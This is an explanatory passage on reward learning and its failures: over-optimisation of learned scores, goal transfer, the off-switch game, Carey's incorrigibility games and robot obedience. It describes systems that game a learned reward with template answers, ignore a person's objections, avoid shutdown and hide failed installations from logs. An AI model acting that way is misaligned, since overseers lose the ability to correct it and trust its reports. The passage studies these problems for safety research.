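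Suppose a city has a very large number of cafés. For 99% of them, the learned score equals the café's true value to Alice, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other 1% are loud station kiosks that are worth 1 to Alice but score 12 because they are so cheap. Someone checking randomly chosen cafés would find the score right 99% of the time. The table shows what happens when the system picks the highest-scoring café from a random sample.

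| Cafés compared | Average score of the chosen café | Average true value to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| 500 | 12.0 | 1.1 |

When the system compares ten cafés, Alice does much better than with a random pick, because the system usually finds a good café and seldom comes across a kiosk. When it compares 500, it nearly always finds a kiosk and sends her there. The score keeps rising as the system compares more cafés, so anyone who watched only the score would think the system was still improving.

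Real errors are probably also more common among high-scoring options, because those options tend to be extreme in some way, such as being the cheapest in the city, and the learner has few examples of Alice choosing among extremes.

### Where the learned score and the true quality part

Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the stage at which raising the learned score lowers the true reward. In the best-known early measurement, from 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the truth. As training moved a language model away from its starting policy, the true score first rose with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and starting policies, then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports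 a similar decline in methods that train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a rubric (a list of criteria) for each question. A cheap language model, GPT-4o mini, judged which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Like a reward from a model fitted to human choices, this reward is an imperfect stand-in for quality. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions. The researchers took the stronger judge's score as their best estimate of true quality.

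On 1,000 medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

Many rubrics repeat general criteria such as "well-organized". A model can learn to meet that criterion on every question by opening with a bulleted summary, whatever else the answer contains. The researchers found that the model's later answers had become more uniform and template-like, which fits this explanation.

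The stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift the judge's whole curve, so it couldn't make that curve fall while the other rose. They acknowledge that this argument fails if the judge's errors change as the answers change, so they also examined the answers and the criteria behind the disagreement. People didn't grade the answers throughout training, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

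The proposed remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut always raises the score. Late in training, this raised the largest model's average score from the stronger judge by up to 2 points on the medical questions and 7 on the science questions. The science score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak.

### When a learned goal carries over to new places

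Over-optimisation can happen while a system stays in one environment. Moving the system to a new environment, such as another city, adds a different risk, because errors in the inferred goal that made no difference before may determine what the system does there. Observing a person in sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity about their goal. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how a learner should choose those environments. Its learner requests the next demonstration in the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the goal that are still most uncertain.

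They proved a limit on how much reward a person loses when a system plans with the learned goal in a new environment. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it has the form

loss in the new environment ≤ A/N + B + C

N is the number of demonstrations, so the first term shrinks as the learner sees more of them. B covers anything that matters in the new environment but could not be learned from any of the training environments. If price and quiet are perfectly correlated in every neighbourhood where the learner has watched Alice, B stays the same no matter how long it watches.

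C accounts for demonstrators who are slightly mistaken. It is the most reward the demonstrator loses in any training environment by not behaving in the best way for her true goal. If Alice's habits are nearly right for her, the learned goal will be nearly right too. More demonstrations won't remove the remaining error, because each one contains the same mistake.

This result is more encouraging than the finding that a tiny error in the discount factor can reverse Alice's inferred preferences. But it applies only to people who behave exactly as the model predicts for some reward function close to their own. It doesn't apply to the maze walker who overlooked the notches, because no single reward function explained all three of their paths.

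In simulations, the learner could observe an expert in ten training environments, each with 20 states. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested what it had learned in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss across those new environments, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set.

| Method | Training environments all about equally different | Some alike, others very different |
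|---|---|---|
| Goal inferred, learner chooses the environments | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Goal inferred, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Goal inferred from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

In tests, a learner that inferred an expert's goal from a single environment did worse in new environments than one that copied the expert's behaviour. The usual argument for inferring goals is that they carry over to new environments better than copied behaviour does, but in these tests that was true only when the learner had seen the expert in several environments.

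The learner often asked for demonstrations in mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the squares within reach are all equally rewarding. Real people's demonstrations in these mazes would be harder to interpret, because people might search for a way out or give up. The experts in the experiments were also simulated, and the learner knew how randomly they acted and which features their goals were built from.

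### Asking before acting

A system that treats its inferred goal as uncertain could ask before it acts. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a cooperative game between a person and a robot, in which the robot has to maximise the person's reward without knowing what it is. Both players receive that reward, so the person has a reason to teach the robot what it is.

In one of their examples, a person can make two office supplies, and then a robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. Acting alone, she would make two staples. The robot would learn only that she prefers staples and, with no other information, would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 now, but the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman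 Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented a faster way to solve such games, without assuming that the person is perfectly rational. The solutions it found also included this kind of teaching.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot in this position would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off.

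Suppose Alice's system could sign a lease for her on a cheap flat beside a motorway, far from her office. It estimates a 60% chance that the lease is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Signing at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the system asks first and Alice always decides correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops it whenever the lease would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational person is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the system estimates that the action could be either good or bad. The benefit depends on the person's decision carrying information, so a system would gain nothing from an off switch that was pressed at random.

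People also make wrong decisions. In the lease example, asking Alice is better than signing only if her chance of deciding wrongly is below the 40% probability that the system assigns to the lease being bad. If the system were 95% sure that the lease was good, it would ask only if it thought she decided wrongly less than 5% of the time. Sometimes a system should rely on its own judgement in this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

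Programmers could make the system less certain, but it is most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Excess uncertainty does more harm when the system has many actions to choose from. A system that treats every reward function as possible can't even find a cautious policy, since any policy might then lead to half the largest possible regret. The game also leaves out other sources of information. A system that had them might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself.

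### How a learner becomes sure of something false

The argument for asking assumes that the system's uncertainty is justified, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a misspecified model to later work. Suppose Alice wants quiet, but the learner considers only two explanations of her choices, that she wants low prices or that she wants short walks, and gives them equal probability at first. Each morning she chooses between two cafés, and her choice has a 40% chance if she wants low prices and a 20% chance if she wants short walks.

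Each observation doubles the odds in favour of low prices. After ten mornings, the odds are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, so the learner assigns a probability of 99.9% to a false hypothesis. More mornings of the same kind would raise that probability further, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidate hypotheses with each other.

The cheap flat by the motorway is worth 10 to Alice if she wants low prices and −10 if she wants short walks. The system now puts the chance that the lease is bad at only 0.1%. If it puts the chance that Alice decides wrongly at even 1%, it will sign without consulting her.

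Suppose Alice finds out beforehand and objects, but the system is free to ignore her. It treats her objection as evidence but still assigns a 91% probability to her wanting low prices, so it signs the lease anyway. A second, independent objection would stop it from signing, but only by raising the probability that she wants short walks to about 90%, and she doesn't want those either.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed games in which nothing the person says can correct a faulty system. A system chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct and can give the system orders. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the system values the risky action at 2 or 54. A faulty system always takes the risky action, because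 it values it at more than the safe one. The person therefore gets −50 in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives.

The faulty system assigns the right probabilities to the cases it might be in, but it assigns no probability to an error in its reward function. An off switch it can ignore doesn't help either. If programmers hard-code the system to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and switch off any system that does something else, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty system will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can.

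Carey also tried rewarding the system for accepting shutdown. With a large reward, even a system without the fault switches itself off, which makes it useless. With a reward that exactly replaces what it would have received by continuing, the system accepts shutdown if avoiding it brings a small disadvantage, but avoids shutdown if doing so brings a small advantage. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of added reward functions is enough to keep a system correctable in an adapted version of the one-step off-switch game, though programmers would still have to specify those functions correctly.

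Carey's games show that uncertainty about the goal isn't enough to make a system safe. Carey chose the errors and rewards to make this point, so the games don't show how often real systems would fail this way.

### Obedience and checks on the fit

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that infers a person's goal from the orders and then does what it thinks is best. If the second robot's model is correct and the person sometimes gives poor orders, the second robot does better on average, but it can do so only by sometimes disobeying.

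When the robot's model lacks features that the person cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. When the model has unnecessary features, the robot obeys more and still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving the robot a more complex model than it seems to need. With more features, the robot can find a sensible reason for more of the person's orders, so it dismisses fewer of them as mistakes. However, it also needs more data to avoid mistaking coincidences for preferences, and the extra features don't help if the one that matters is still missing.

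Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect a missing feature. Suppose it compares three cafés only on price and distance. One is cheap and close, one is expensive and far away, and the third is exactly halfway between them on both features. No weights on price and distance, positive or negative, make the middle café the single best choice, so the robot will overrule Alice if she orders from it because it is quiet. But a robot that uses maximum likelihood and has the right features should obey nearly every first order, because some goal almost always fits a single choice. A robot that disobeys first orders therefore has evidence that its features are wrong, and can go back to following orders.

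A similar check would catch the learner that was 99.9% sure about low prices. If Alice had tossed a coin each morning, each of her choices would have had a 50% chance, compared with 40% under the learner's favoured explanation. Her ten-day record is therefore about nine times as probable under coin tossing. The robot arm that tested its own hypotheses used the same idea when it treated a low β as a warning.

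These checks fail when a wrong explanation fits well. Carey describes a system that confuses two actions and always performs the worse one. Suppose Alice always orders coffee with oat milk, but the system records only "coffee with milk" and delivers cow's milk. It passes the check because it predicts her orders perfectly, but it gets every coffee wrong. If the two actions were "shut down" and something harmful, the system could ignore shutdown orders forever. Even checks that work have drawbacks, because the person has to supervise the system during the test, and a system that fails the test and then only follows orders can't improve on the person's decisions.

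### Optimising less

Searching less hard for a high score also limits the harm. In the café example, comparing ten cafés gave Alice 8.3 on average, while comparing 500 gave her 1.1. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses systems that generate several answers and favour the ones a reward model scores highly. When the reward model contains errors, the paper's bounds support an intermediate strength of selection.

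*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect exactly for a system with only five possible outputs. When the learned score overrates poor outputs that the system rarely produces, stronger optimisation first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. A method that limits how far the system can move from its original behaviour finishes at 0.60, close to the best result. But when the score overrates an output that the system already produces often, the system can move directly to that output despite the limit. In one such case, the true reward is only 0.04 while the learned score is 0.87.

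Limited optimisation therefore protects Alice from strange options that the system would have to search for, but not from an error about the café next door. It also loses some of the benefit of optimising when the scores are right. With no kiosks in the city, comparing 500 cafés would have given her almost 10. To find the best point to stop optimising, developers need an independent measure of true quality, which can be expensive. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the one used for training.

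### Correcting the goal as the system goes along

Developers can also collect new judgements on the system's new behaviour and fit the reward model again. This adds data where the old model was least reliable, since the new behaviour is often unlike anything in the original record. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this process. A large reward model stood in for the human annotators, and much smaller reward models learned from its choices.

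Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method tested. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest. Starting each round of training from the original language model was reliable but limited how far the system could improve, while starting from the latest version often failed to undo bad behaviour learned in earlier rounds.

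The simulated annotator never got tired, misread an answer or was misled by a persuasive one, and its preferences were correct by definition. Human annotators can correct only the errors they notice. If a system has learned to hide failed installations from the log, new comparisons based on that log will reward it for hiding them again. Each new round of comparisons also takes up annotators' time.

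Corrections must come early enough to be useful. If the system orders Alice the wrong lunch, she can tell it so and get a better one tomorrow. If it signs a two-year lease on the flat by the motorway, its next estimate of what she wants may be much better, but she will still be bound by the lease.
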